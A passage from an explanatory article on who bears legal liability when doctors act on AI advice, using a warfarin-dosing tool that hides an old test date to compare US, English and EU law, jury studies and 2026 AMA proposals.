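| 1 | Standard care | Right | Accepts it | Recovers | No |
| 2 | Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Is injured | Probably |
| 3 | Standard care | Wrong | Accepts it | Is injured | Probably not |
| 4 | Standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |
| 5 | Nonstandard care | Right | Accepts it | Recovers | No |
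| 6 | Nonstandard care | Right | Rejects it | Is injured | Probably not |
| 7 | Nonstandard care | Wrong | Accepts it | Is injured | Probably |
| 8 | Nonstandard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |

In four of the eight outcomes the patient recovers, so there is no injury to sue over. In the other four, liability depends on which drug the doctor prescribed. A doctor who injures a patient with Newdrug is probably liable whether the AI recommended it (row 7) or advised against it (row 2). A doctor who injures a patient with Oldrug is probably not liable, even after ignoring correct advice from the AI (row 6).

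This gives doctors a legal reason to provide conventional care whatever the model recommends, and to use the model only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Suppose a model's nonstandard recommendations are right nine times in ten. A doctor who accepts them all injures one patient in ten and is probably liable to that patient. A doctor who rejects them all injures nine in ten and is probably liable to none of them. (Real choices are seldom this clear, because a standard treatment usually helps some patients and the doctor can't know in advance who they are.)

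Rows 6 and 7 could change if following a model's advice becomes part of the standard of care. In row 7, a doctor who accepted the wrong advice could then argue that competent colleagues would have done the same. Price and his co-authors think this change could come fairly soon. They are more doubtful about row 6, where doctors would become liable for rejecting good advice. US courts generally protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, so doctors could keep using older methods for years after most colleagues had abandoned them.

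Courts would decide separately, for each kind of tool and each field of medicine, whether a careful doctor must use AI. They would hear from expert witnesses about what competent doctors do, and might also consider guidelines and regulators' approvals. Few of the US doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey used AI to help with diagnosis, which makes it hard to argue that a careful doctor must do so. More used it to summarise research, so the argument may succeed there first.

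Even then, doctors would have to use the model with reasonable care. Price and his co-authors give the example of a system that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with mild nausea. Courts are unlikely to excuse a doctor for following that advice, however common the system is.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In a US trial, jurors often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether ordinary people would reach the verdicts in the table. In March 2020, they asked about 2,000 US adults to imagine a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed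 in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with people in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The average ratings, in which a higher number is better for the doctor, were:

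| What the doctor did | Liable under the table above? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Probably not | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | Probably | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Probably | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | Probably not | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

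Participants rated a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice about as reasonable as one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. Participants in the 2020 study slightly preferred the doctor who had followed the AI. If only standard care mattered, the first and last rows would have the highest ratings. Both teams conclude that people give a doctor credit for providing standard care and also for following the AI.

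Based on these results, a doctor who accepts bad nonstandard advice may be safer in front of a jury than the legal theory suggests, but the doctor gets less protection from rejecting it. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The experiments left out much of a trial, including expert witnesses and discussion among jurors. In the 2020 version, participants learned that the AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals, which a general chatbot would not have. The patient was harmed in every version, so a doctor who rejected the AI's advice had always turned down the better dose. Participants may have judged those doctors partly with hindsight.

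AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had flagged the abnormality, and less likely to side with the patient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. In a later study, mock jurors tended to favour a radiologist who had read a CT scan first without AI and then again with its feedback.

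This last result suggests that recording an answer before consulting a model could help a doctor in court as well as in the clinic. But a scan shows jurors what the radiologist missed. They might react differently to a paragraph of advice from a language model, especially if the doctor had good reason to doubt it.

### The warfarin case, with the date visible and hidden

Suppose the screen showed the model's recommendation, the clotting result and the date of the test, which was six weeks earlier. A careful doctor would want a recent result before raising this patient's dose. The model's advice therefore departed from standard care and was wrong, and the doctor accepted it, as in row 7. The doctor is probably liable, and the model's suggestion is not a defence.

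The mock jurors' leniency may not help this doctor much, because the doctor in the experiments deliberately chose between two doses, whereas this one overlooked a date. An expert witness would only have to say that a careful doctor reads the date.

The patient would still have to prove causation. If a new blood test would also have shown that the dose was too low, the doctor would have raised it anyway, and failing to notice the date would have made no difference. If a new test would have come back normal, the case that the mistake caused the bleeding is much stronger.

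Now suppose the screen showed the result without a date. The doctor could say that nothing on the screen looked wrong. The patient's lawyer would reply that a clotting result without a date is no basis for a warfarin dose, and that a careful doctor would have looked up the date. The doctor would probably still lose if the original laboratory report was one click away.

The doctor would have a better defence if the software had displayed the wrong date, perhaps because someone had copied the old result into yesterday's note, or if the doctor had no practical way to open the original report. A court could find that any careful doctor would have made the same decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA has raised this kind of problem, where a plausible recommendation depends on incomplete or outdated information that the doctor may be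 unable to verify. In November 2026 the association called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended.

If the doctor was not negligent, the patient would need a claim against the hospital or the developer.

### Claims against the hospital

Under a rule called *respondeat superior*, a hospital is liable for negligence by its employees in the course of their work. Most US nurses are hospital employees, but many doctors are independent contractors. A patient treated by a contractor may still have a claim against the hospital if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that.

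These claims require a doctor or nurse to have been negligent. If the date was visible, the patient could probably sue both the doctor and the doctor's employer. If the screen showed a false date and the doctor was careful, there may have been no such negligence, and the patient would have to show that the hospital itself was at fault.

The most promising argument concerns the hospital's choice of tool. US hospitals have a duty to check doctors' competence before appointing them and regularly afterwards. Price and his co-authors suggest that a patient could argue for a similar duty to check AI tools. The hospital would have to examine the tool's past errors, whether anyone had certified it, and how it would fit into the staff's work. In the warfarin case, the patient's lawyer would ask whether anyone had tested the tool with old results, and whether other doctors had complained about missing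 dates.

Courts might not accept the comparison between buying software and appointing a doctor. Even if they did, they would judge the hospital partly by what other hospitals do, and hospitals have not yet settled on a usual practice. Price and his co-authors think courts are unlikely to require hospitals to supervise every recommendation as the model makes it.

In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to make a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant that the treating doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant's safety, but noted that repeating the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might bring little benefit. Both the refusal and the point about the FDA carry less weight for a language model that the hospital chose itself and the FDA never reviewed. But many hospitals lack the expertise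 to examine a model properly.

A hospital that takes on more of the liability could still end up better off if AI prevents enough injuries. Price and his co-authors imagine 150 injuries a year, with doctors, hospitals and developers each liable for 50. AI then moves the doctors' share to the hospital, which becomes liable for two-thirds of the injuries. If AI also cuts injuries by 60 percent, the hospital is liable for 40 of the remaining 60. If it cuts them by only 40 percent, the hospital is liable for 60 of the remaining 90. The hospital breaks even when injuries fall by half. If they fall by less, it has a financial reason to refuse a tool that would make patients safer.

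### Claims against the developer

A patient can sue a developer for negligence, but may find it hard to prove what the company did wrong. Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

US courts recognise three kinds of defect. A design defect is present in every copy of the product. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. A marketing defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction. If the developer designed the warfarin tool to display results without dates, the patient could claim a design defect. If the developer knew that the tool sometimes retrieved old results and didn't tell anyone, the patient could also claim a failure to warn.

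To bring a product liability claim, the patient first has to persuade the court that the software is a product. Most US courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to healthcare software, treating it as a service that supports a doctor's decision. This may be changing. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court held in May 2025 that an AI chatbot can be a product for a claim of defective design. The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to proceed, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a higher court had reviewed it. The case also involved a chatbot that people used without a doctor in between.

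FDA review rarely blocks state-law claims over medical AI. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state claims over a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused that protection to a device the FDA cleared because it was similar to one already on sale. Almost all AI devices have taken that easier route, and only three had gone through premarket approval when Price and his co-authors wrote in 2024. Many tools that give doctors recommendations they can check do not legally count as devices, so this protection does not apply to them.

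The developer may have a better defence in the learned intermediary doctrine, which US courts developed for medicines and medical devices. A drug company usually meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and can judge how the warning applies. If the doctor fails to pass on an important risk, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

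Etkin and Joralemon argue that this defence may also protect the developer of a model that advises a doctor. In the warfarin case, the developer could point to an instruction telling doctors to check the date of every test. But the doctrine covers claims about warnings, so it wouldn't protect the developer from a claim that it should have designed the screen to show the date.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on AI and misdiagnosis, argues that the learned intermediary doctrine fits language models poorly. The doctrine assumes that the doctor can evaluate the risk, but a developer may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect fluently written but invented evidence. This objection is stronger when the tool hides the dates of its results, because a general warning that results may be old doesn't tell the doctor which ones are. If the dates are clearly shown, the doctor can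 act as the intermediary.

When a chatbot advises a patient directly, the developer can't defend itself by saying it warned the doctor. Etkin and Joralemon think doctors may acquire a new duty as a result, because a careful doctor might be expected to ask whether the patient has taken a chatbot's advice about their medicines. In a 2024 survey they cite, 21.5 percent of 2,406 US adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medicines because of what it told them. A patient who had skipped warfarin tablets on a chatbot's advice could have a misleadingly low clotting test result, and a doctor who didn't ask might raise the dose unnecessarily.

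### What courts have decided so far

Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reviewed more than 800 US injury cases involving AI or ordinary software, in medicine and elsewhere. In a Stanford interview about their 2024 article, Mello said the courts had given only weak indications of how they would treat AI itself. But there were enough cases about ordinary software to suggest how judges would approach AI.

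Mello and Guha propose that hospitals assess a tool's legal risk by asking how likely the model is to make an error, how likely a person or another system is to catch it, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and how likely the injured patient is to be compensated. A warfarin tool that hides dates is risky on at least two of these counts, since the error is hard to catch and can cause serious bleeding. Mello also said that courts have historically not enforced product makers' disclaimers of liability for personal injury. If a court accepts that the software is a product, a notice that the model is not for medical use may therefore protect its developer less than it seems to.

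In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court decided one of the closest medical cases, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), which concerns screening software rather than a language model. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests in 2015 because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic's staff did the tests and sent the measurements to the software company, HeartWise, whose staff entered them into a program that labelled each result normal or abnormal. The program labelled his heart ultrasound normal, and a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy, according to his mother. He died of an inherited heart condition less than three weeks later.

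His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge had ended the whole case before trial, and the Supreme Court gave a different answer on each part:

| Claim | Decision |
|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissal upheld |
| Fraud by HeartWise, through claims on its website | Revived |
| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Revived, because they had never asked the judge to dismiss it |
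| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissal upheld |

Bettelheim writes that HeartWise escaped liability because its licensing agreement left medical decisions to the doctors. That was one reason, but the court's opinion gives others. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for using accurate rules to label the results. The widow had not claimed that it failed at either, and she had no evidence that it did. Her own heart specialist said he was not criticising HeartWise and blamed the clinic for giving a 29-year-old a set of tests designed for people in their fifties.

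The decision therefore doesn't protect developers whose software gives wrong results. A patient with evidence that a program had mishandled a clotting result would have a much stronger case. HeartWise still faced the fraud claim, because a jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. One justice disagreed, noting that Sampson had written "Sister" on a form that asked how he had heard of the clinic. The court sent the question of whether the doctors had been negligent back to the trial court.

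None of these sources cites a court ruling on a doctor's use of a language model, including Etkin and Joralemon in June 2026 and Bettelheim that November. In 2024, Price and his co-authors knew of no decision that directly addressed liability for healthcare AI. There may still be some rulings, because trial courts don't publish all of them. Many malpractice claims also settle before a court decides them.

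NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites. In the United States, Scott Winters is suing OpenAI for negligence and practising medicine without authorisation, according to Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*. He says ChatGPT told him that his dizzy spells were not dangerous. He was later hospitalised with a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Winters consulted the chatbot himself, so his case may clarify a developer's duties to patients but won't settle a doctor's duties when using a model.

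### England and the European Union

Under the test English courts use from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who raised a warfarin dose because of an old blood test could not defend the decision just by showing that colleagues do the same. There would also have to be a good reason for the practice.

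As in the United States, the patient has to prove breach and causation. English judges often look at clinical guidelines, and a doctor who departs from one without explanation may be found negligent. Berz argues that doctors should be obliged to use or follow a model only when a health institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its advice, and that better average accuracy is not enough by itself. She also argues that existing case law allows a court to draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control. For example, if a hospital had kept no record of whether the screen showed a date, the court might infer that no date was shown.

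The law on doctors' negligence differs between EU countries. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that doctors are not automatically liable for technical errors in a device, and that the profession has not yet developed a specialist standard for using AI. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims over AI, but has since withdrawn it.

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, even when a customer uses it over the internet. A developer can therefore be liable for a defect without having been careless. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products generally stay under the old ones. Member states have to write the directive into national law. According to *Beyond Automation*, an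 article on medical responsibility, the directive's practical effect will depend partly on how they do so.

Under the reform, the patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* therefore overstates the change when it describes the reform as removing the need to prove a specific defect in an algorithm. However, the directive requires courts to presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can then try to disprove it.

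Developers may argue that bad advice is not a defective product. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A developer could compare a wrong warfarin dose to that advice. The patient could reply that the fault was in the software, which had retrieved an old result and hidden its date. The patient seems to have the better argument, but courts have not yet decided the question under the new directive.

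The UK has left the EU and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European rules. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity. Software built into a machine can count as part of the machine, but it is doubtful whether a program that a hospital uses over the internet counts as goods. The Act also lacks the new directive's presumptions. A patient in Germany who bled because a newly marketed tool hid a date could therefore have a claim against its developer without proving negligence. A patient in England with the same injury would probably have to prove that the doctor, the hospital or the developer had been negligent.

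## Agreeing on each party's responsibility before use

The patient who bled on the higher warfarin dose may have to sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer to find out which of them was at fault. These three can settle much of that question before anyone uses the tool by agreeing who must display the date of a clotting test, who must try the tool on old results, who must read the date, and who pays if one of them fails to do its part. The patient is not a party to this agreement and can still sue any of them, so the agreement mainly decides how they split the cost. But it also gives the developer a reason to display the date if the developer must pay for harm caused by hiding it.

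### Five principles for dividing responsibility

Most proposals for dividing responsibility rest on one or more of these principles:

- **Control:** the party whose action or design produced the error should bear the cost.
- **Knowledge:** the party that knew about the risk, or should have known, should bear it.
- **Prevention:** the party that could have prevented the harm most easily should bear it.
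- **Profit:** the party that earns money from the tool should pay for its failures.
- **Ability to pay:** the party that can afford to compensate the patient should do so.

They don't always point to the same party. The table covers three cases: the screen shows the date of the old clotting test, the developer left the date out, or the hospital switched it off to save space.

| Principle | Date on the screen | Developer left it out | Hospital switched it off |
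|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Doctor and developer | Developer | Hospital |
| Knowledge | Developer for the tool, doctor for the patient | Developer | Hospital, if the developer had warned it |
| Prevention | Doctor or developer | Developer | Hospital |
| Profit | Developer, and the hospital if the tool saves it money | The same | The same |
| Ability to pay | Whoever has the most money or insurance, often the hospital | The same | The same |

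When the date is missing, control, knowledge and prevention are all reasons to hold whoever removed it responsible. Responsibility is less clear if the date is visible. The doctor made the final decision and could have prevented the bleed by reading one line. But the developer probably knows better than any single doctor how often its program retrieves old results, and could have stopped the program from suggesting a dose based on one.

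The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a hospital's doctors review 20,000 warfarin doses a year, and opening the original laboratory report to check its date takes 30 seconds. Checking every date would take them about 167 hours a year. If a programmer can add the date to the screen in 80 hours, the developer does that work once for all its customers. Doctors would then need about two seconds to read each date, or 11 hours a year across the hospital. Until the date is on the screen, the developer can prevent mistakes about it with less work than the doctors can. After that, doctors can prevent them with little work.

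If the developer had to pay compensation because it profits from the tool, it would pay even when a doctor ignored a red warning about the date. That seems unfair in a single case, though it would encourage the developer to design warnings that doctors notice. A party's ability to pay doesn't show whether it was at fault, but a patient gains little from winning a case against a bankrupt company.

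A good agreement can use several of these principles for different purposes. Control, knowledge and prevention are the best guides to who should bear the final cost. Ability to pay is a better guide to who should guarantee the patient's compensation, and profit is a better guide to who should buy the insurance.

### What the AMA proposed in autumn 2026

The AMA represents doctors, who would gain if liability moved to hospitals and developers, and it has wanted this change for some time. In a December 2024 issue brief, it made doctors' liability for using or not using AI one of three priorities for state laws. In its 2025 submission on the federal AI action plan, it called liability a top concern for doctors. Between 13 October and 12 November 2026, it published four more detailed documents.

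The 13 October framework covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Kallur, who co-wrote a summary for the *National Law Review*, lists the questions the AMA wants health care providers to ask:

1. What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
3. What may it do, and under what human or institutional oversight?
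4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

A hospital might answer that the warfarin tool is for adults on long-term treatment, that staff have tested it on old and missing results, and that it may suggest a dose but not order one. If later results were worse, the hospital would reduce what the tool may do, because the AMA wants providers to keep reviewing the evidence and the oversight.

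On the fourth question, the AMA would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. These criteria cover three of the five principles above and leave out profit and ability to pay. The framework is voluntary. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), the AMA will use the questions to guide its work on liability, licensing and regulation.

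The liability brief followed on 29 October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA gives doctors, developers and health organisations distinct responsibilities, and argues that doctors shouldn't have to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also criticises the indemnity clauses in developers' contracts, by which one party agrees to cover another's losses from claims.

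On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, called for new laws based on these ideas. It wants protection for doctors who use a tool as intended and those who choose not to use one or decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. When a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable. Bettelheim adds that hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

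Doctors risk being blamed for declining AI advice, which is a reason to protect them by law. In the mock-jury experiments described earlier, participants were harder on a doctor who rejected standard advice from an AI system than on one who accepted it. But a doctor who rejects correct advice to keep a warfarin dose steady, and then doubles it without a blood test, has been careless whatever the model recommended. Under a well-drafted law, declining AI advice would not be negligent in itself, and courts would judge the treatment the doctor chose instead.

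"As intended" needs a careful definition too, because the developer writes the instructions. A developer could remove doctors' protection just by instructing them to verify every item of patient data, since almost any doctor who missed an error would then not have used the tool as intended. A law could prevent this by counting only instructions that a doctor can follow in an ordinary appointment, with the information on the screen.

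Legislators would also have to decide when an organisation "requires" a tool. A written order is easy to recognise, but a hospital can also leave doctors little choice by building the tool into the records system and setting appointments too short to manage without it. The policy should cover this case as well.

Three days later, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, released the proceedings of a joint forum. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026), a repost of the announcement, lists the priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The federation's involvement matters because a law protecting doctors from lawsuits would not necessarily stop medical boards from disciplining them. KFF reports that a federation working group began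 drafting recommendations for the boards in early October.

### Where the other parties stand

In the UK, the Medical Protection Society published a 2026 report on doctors as a "liability sink", a person held legally liable for a system's errors that they could not control. The doctor who sees a clotting result with a false date fits this description well, but the one who overlooks a visible date does not, because reading it was within the doctor's control. Like the AMA, the society has an interest in who is held responsible. Doctors pay it to help them with claims, so it would save money if developers paid more of those claims.

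Bettelheim reports that hospitals, too, generally support requiring developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform, because the inner workings are hard for a hospital to inspect. That is a good argument about the model itself, but a weaker one about the screen and the connection to the laboratory system, which the hospital can test with a few invented patients.

In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. He said that in most US states, health care providers remain liable when they use an AI tool. Hospitals also worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records, which may need different insurance from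 an injury such as a wrong dose.

Device makers have focused on regulation. According to Bettelheim, their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring after sale that adds work regardless of a product's risk. The AMA has also called for risk-based oversight by the FDA, but the two sides could still disagree about the warfarin tool. A developer might call it low-risk because a doctor approves every dose, while the AMA could reply that approval gives little protection when the date is hidden.

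Some developers apparently think that leaving liability with doctors would cost them customers. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that many companies and trade associations share the AMA's view that putting liability solely on the user would "kill the market". Ehrenfeld is a doctors' advocate describing what companies told him, so this is weak evidence of how they negotiate. In an opinion article, KevinMD (2026) similarly argues that careful clinicians will eventually read the terms and lose trust in a company that puts all the risk of its model's mistakes on them.

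Some want responsibility to stay with the doctor. Under Australian guidance, clinicians remain ultimately responsible for confirming that the records and results they act on are accurate and complete, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. Medical Economics quotes Curtis, a speaker on an AMA panel, as saying that doctors who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". Curtis also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can and can't do. These views are compatible with the AMA's if "responsible" means having to answer for the patient's care, but not if it means paying for every error.

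Injured patients need a defendant who can pay. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* notes that few negligent injuries become claims and that injured patients face significant hurdles in cases about AI. One open question is whether a developer owes the patient any duty when a human makes the decision. If a legislature protected the doctor without answering that question, a patient could lose the claim against the doctor and have none against the developer. Any law that protects doctors should therefore also create a replacement claim for patients. The compulsory insurance that the AMA demands would help ensure that there is money to pay that claim.

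### Would protection make doctors careless?

The main objection to the AMA's proposal is that a doctor who can't be sued has less reason to read the date. Doctors have other reasons to be careful, such as concern for the patient and fear of losing their licence. But checking takes effort, and the planted-error studies suggest that doctors already do too little of it. The AMA replies that doctors can't catch some errors. For example, a doctor can't check a date that is missing, even if they fear a lawsuit.

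Both arguments can be right about different errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool bases 1,000 recommendations on old clotting results. It displays the date of the results in 800 cases and hides it in 200. When the date is visible, doctors who are always liable read it in 70 percent of cases, and doctors who are never liable in 50 percent. When the developer has to pay for errors caused by hidden dates, it fixes the display in 150 of the 200 cases.

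| Rule | Cases with a visible date | Share in which the doctor reads it | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor always liable, developer never | 800 | 70% | 560 | 440 |
| Developer always liable, doctor never | 950 | 50% | 475 | 525 |
| Doctor liable for visible dates, developer for hidden ones | 950 | 70% | 665 | 335 |

Protecting doctors from all liability gives the worst result here, even though the developer improves the tool. This protection would do better than leaving all liability with the doctor only if doctors still read at least 59 percent of the visible dates. The last rule gives each party a reason to do the part it controls.

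None of the trials described so far varied doctors' liability, so nobody knows how much protection from it would reduce checking, if at all. But the last rule catches more errors than complete protection as long as liability makes doctors at least slightly more careful.

A law could enact the last rule by protecting a doctor who used an approved tool, responded as a careful doctor would to what it displayed, and had no practical way to discover that something was missing or false. Courts may reach similar results under existing negligence law, but with a statute, doctors and developers would know the rule in advance.

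### Shared, organisation-wide and no-fault liability

Under shared liability, a court or an agreement assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. Tanner reports that Utah is considering some form of it. If one party can't pay, the amount the patient receives depends on whether the others must cover its share. Suppose the damages are $1 million, with 10 percent of the responsibility on the doctor, 30 percent on the hospital and 60 percent on a developer that has gone bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the patient receives $400,000. If the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them, the hospital may have to pay the full $1 million, with little hope of recovering the developer's share. US states differ on which rule they use. The second is better for the patient and gives the hospital a strong reason to check a developer's finances before buying from it.

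Organisation-wide liability makes the hospital liable for any negligence in the care it provides, whoever was at fault. England already has a similar arrangement for health service staff, under which NHS hospitals, rather than the doctors they employ, pay for negligence in NHS care. Extending the rule to AI would let the patient sue one defendant without having to work out whether the doctor, the software or the laboratory connection had failed. The hospital could then recover money from the developer under their contract.

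A hospital can also test a tool, change its settings and bargain over terms more easily than a doctor can. A small clinic may have none of these advantages, and a large developer could refuse to negotiate with it. A hospital that takes on everyone's liability may also reject a tool that would make patients safer, as the example of 150 injuries in the discussion of hospital liability showed. The rule works best if the hospital can pass on the cost of errors it couldn't have prevented.

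Under a no-fault scheme, the patient has to show that treatment caused the injury but not that anyone was careless. New Zealand compensates many treatment injuries this way and, in return, generally bars patients from suing for compensation. Patients can still complain about a doctor, so the doctor can be held accountable without being liable for compensation.

Developers and hospitals could pay for a similar scheme for medical AI through a charge on each recommendation. If a million recommendations lead to ten injuries that cost an average of $200,000 each, and running the scheme adds 10 percent, the charge is $2.20 per recommendation. The charge should be higher for products that cause more injuries, because a fixed charge would not reward a developer for displaying dates. The people running the scheme would also have to decide which bleeds the tool caused.

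No-fault compensation seems best for patients who are clearly injured but can't inspect the software that contains the evidence. It would need new legislation and a record of injuries large enough to set the charge, and no such record exists for language models. Organisation-wide liability is more practical in the short term because hospitals already have insurance and handle claims.

### Oversight duties in existing law

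In the US, the most relevant rule decides whether the FDA regulates a tool at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support (software that gives a clinician information or advice about a patient) does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices and laboratory instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information.
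- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- The developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

There is a good argument that a warfarin tool meets the last condition if it shows the clotting result, its date and the dosing protocol. A tool that shows only a dose probably would not meet it, and the FDA could regulate it as a device. In its 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA recommended alerting the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data, which seems to include an old clotting result used in place of a current one.

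Under the test, a developer that displays its software's sources can avoid FDA oversight partly because a doctor could read them, even if no doctor does. A doctor's duty to read them then comes only from negligence law and professional rules. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but even a stricter one would not cover software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

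According to the AMA, a US federal rule requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, including AI. The AMA opposed this part of the rule when the government proposed it. Federal regulators have also adopted rules requiring companies that make electronic record systems to give doctors certain information about the AI in those systems. KFF reports that legislatures in 30 states passed 115 measures on AI in 2026, including a California law that requires health facilities to ensure clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI tools. That law would presumably make it hard for a California hospital to punish doctors for overruling a model.

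The EU's AI Act sets out more detailed duties for high-risk systems. Developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act also says that the person overseeing the system should be able to stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital therefore could not satisfy the Act just by adding a doctor's signature to the process.

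These rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the EU delayed them in July 2026 until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a group that has included medical devices. That group would probably include a medical language model that a regulator has certified, but not a general chatbot that its developer doesn't sell for medical use. Until the rules take effect, European hospitals can use the Act's list as a guide when writing their own rules.

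### Who does what

The law leaves many of the practical tasks unassigned, so the parties have to assign them. This table does so for the warfarin tool:

| Stage | Developer | Health organisation | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Disclose the intended use, known weaknesses and test results, including tests with old and missing data | Test the tool on its own past records and check the developer's finances and insurance | Say which decisions the tool would be used for and help choose the test cases |
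| Setting up | Take clotting results from the laboratory system with the date of the blood sample | Decide when a result is too old, and keep the date switched on | Learn the tool's limits and how to report a fault |
| Each recommendation | Display the result, its date and its source, and withhold the dose if any is missing | Give the doctor enough time and a quick way to order a new test | Read the date, ask the patient about changes, and decide |
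| Each update | Announce the change before it takes effect | Repeat the tests and delay the update if they fail | Report answers that seem different from before |
| After a known fault | Warn every customer promptly | Switch off the affected function and tell the staff | Stop relying on that function and recheck affected patients |

Some duties overlap deliberately. The developer and the hospital both test the tool because the developer can't see how a particular hospital stores its results, and the hospital can't see how the model works. The contract should require them to exchange test results before anyone uses the tool to treat a patient, so that neither relies on work the other hasn't done.

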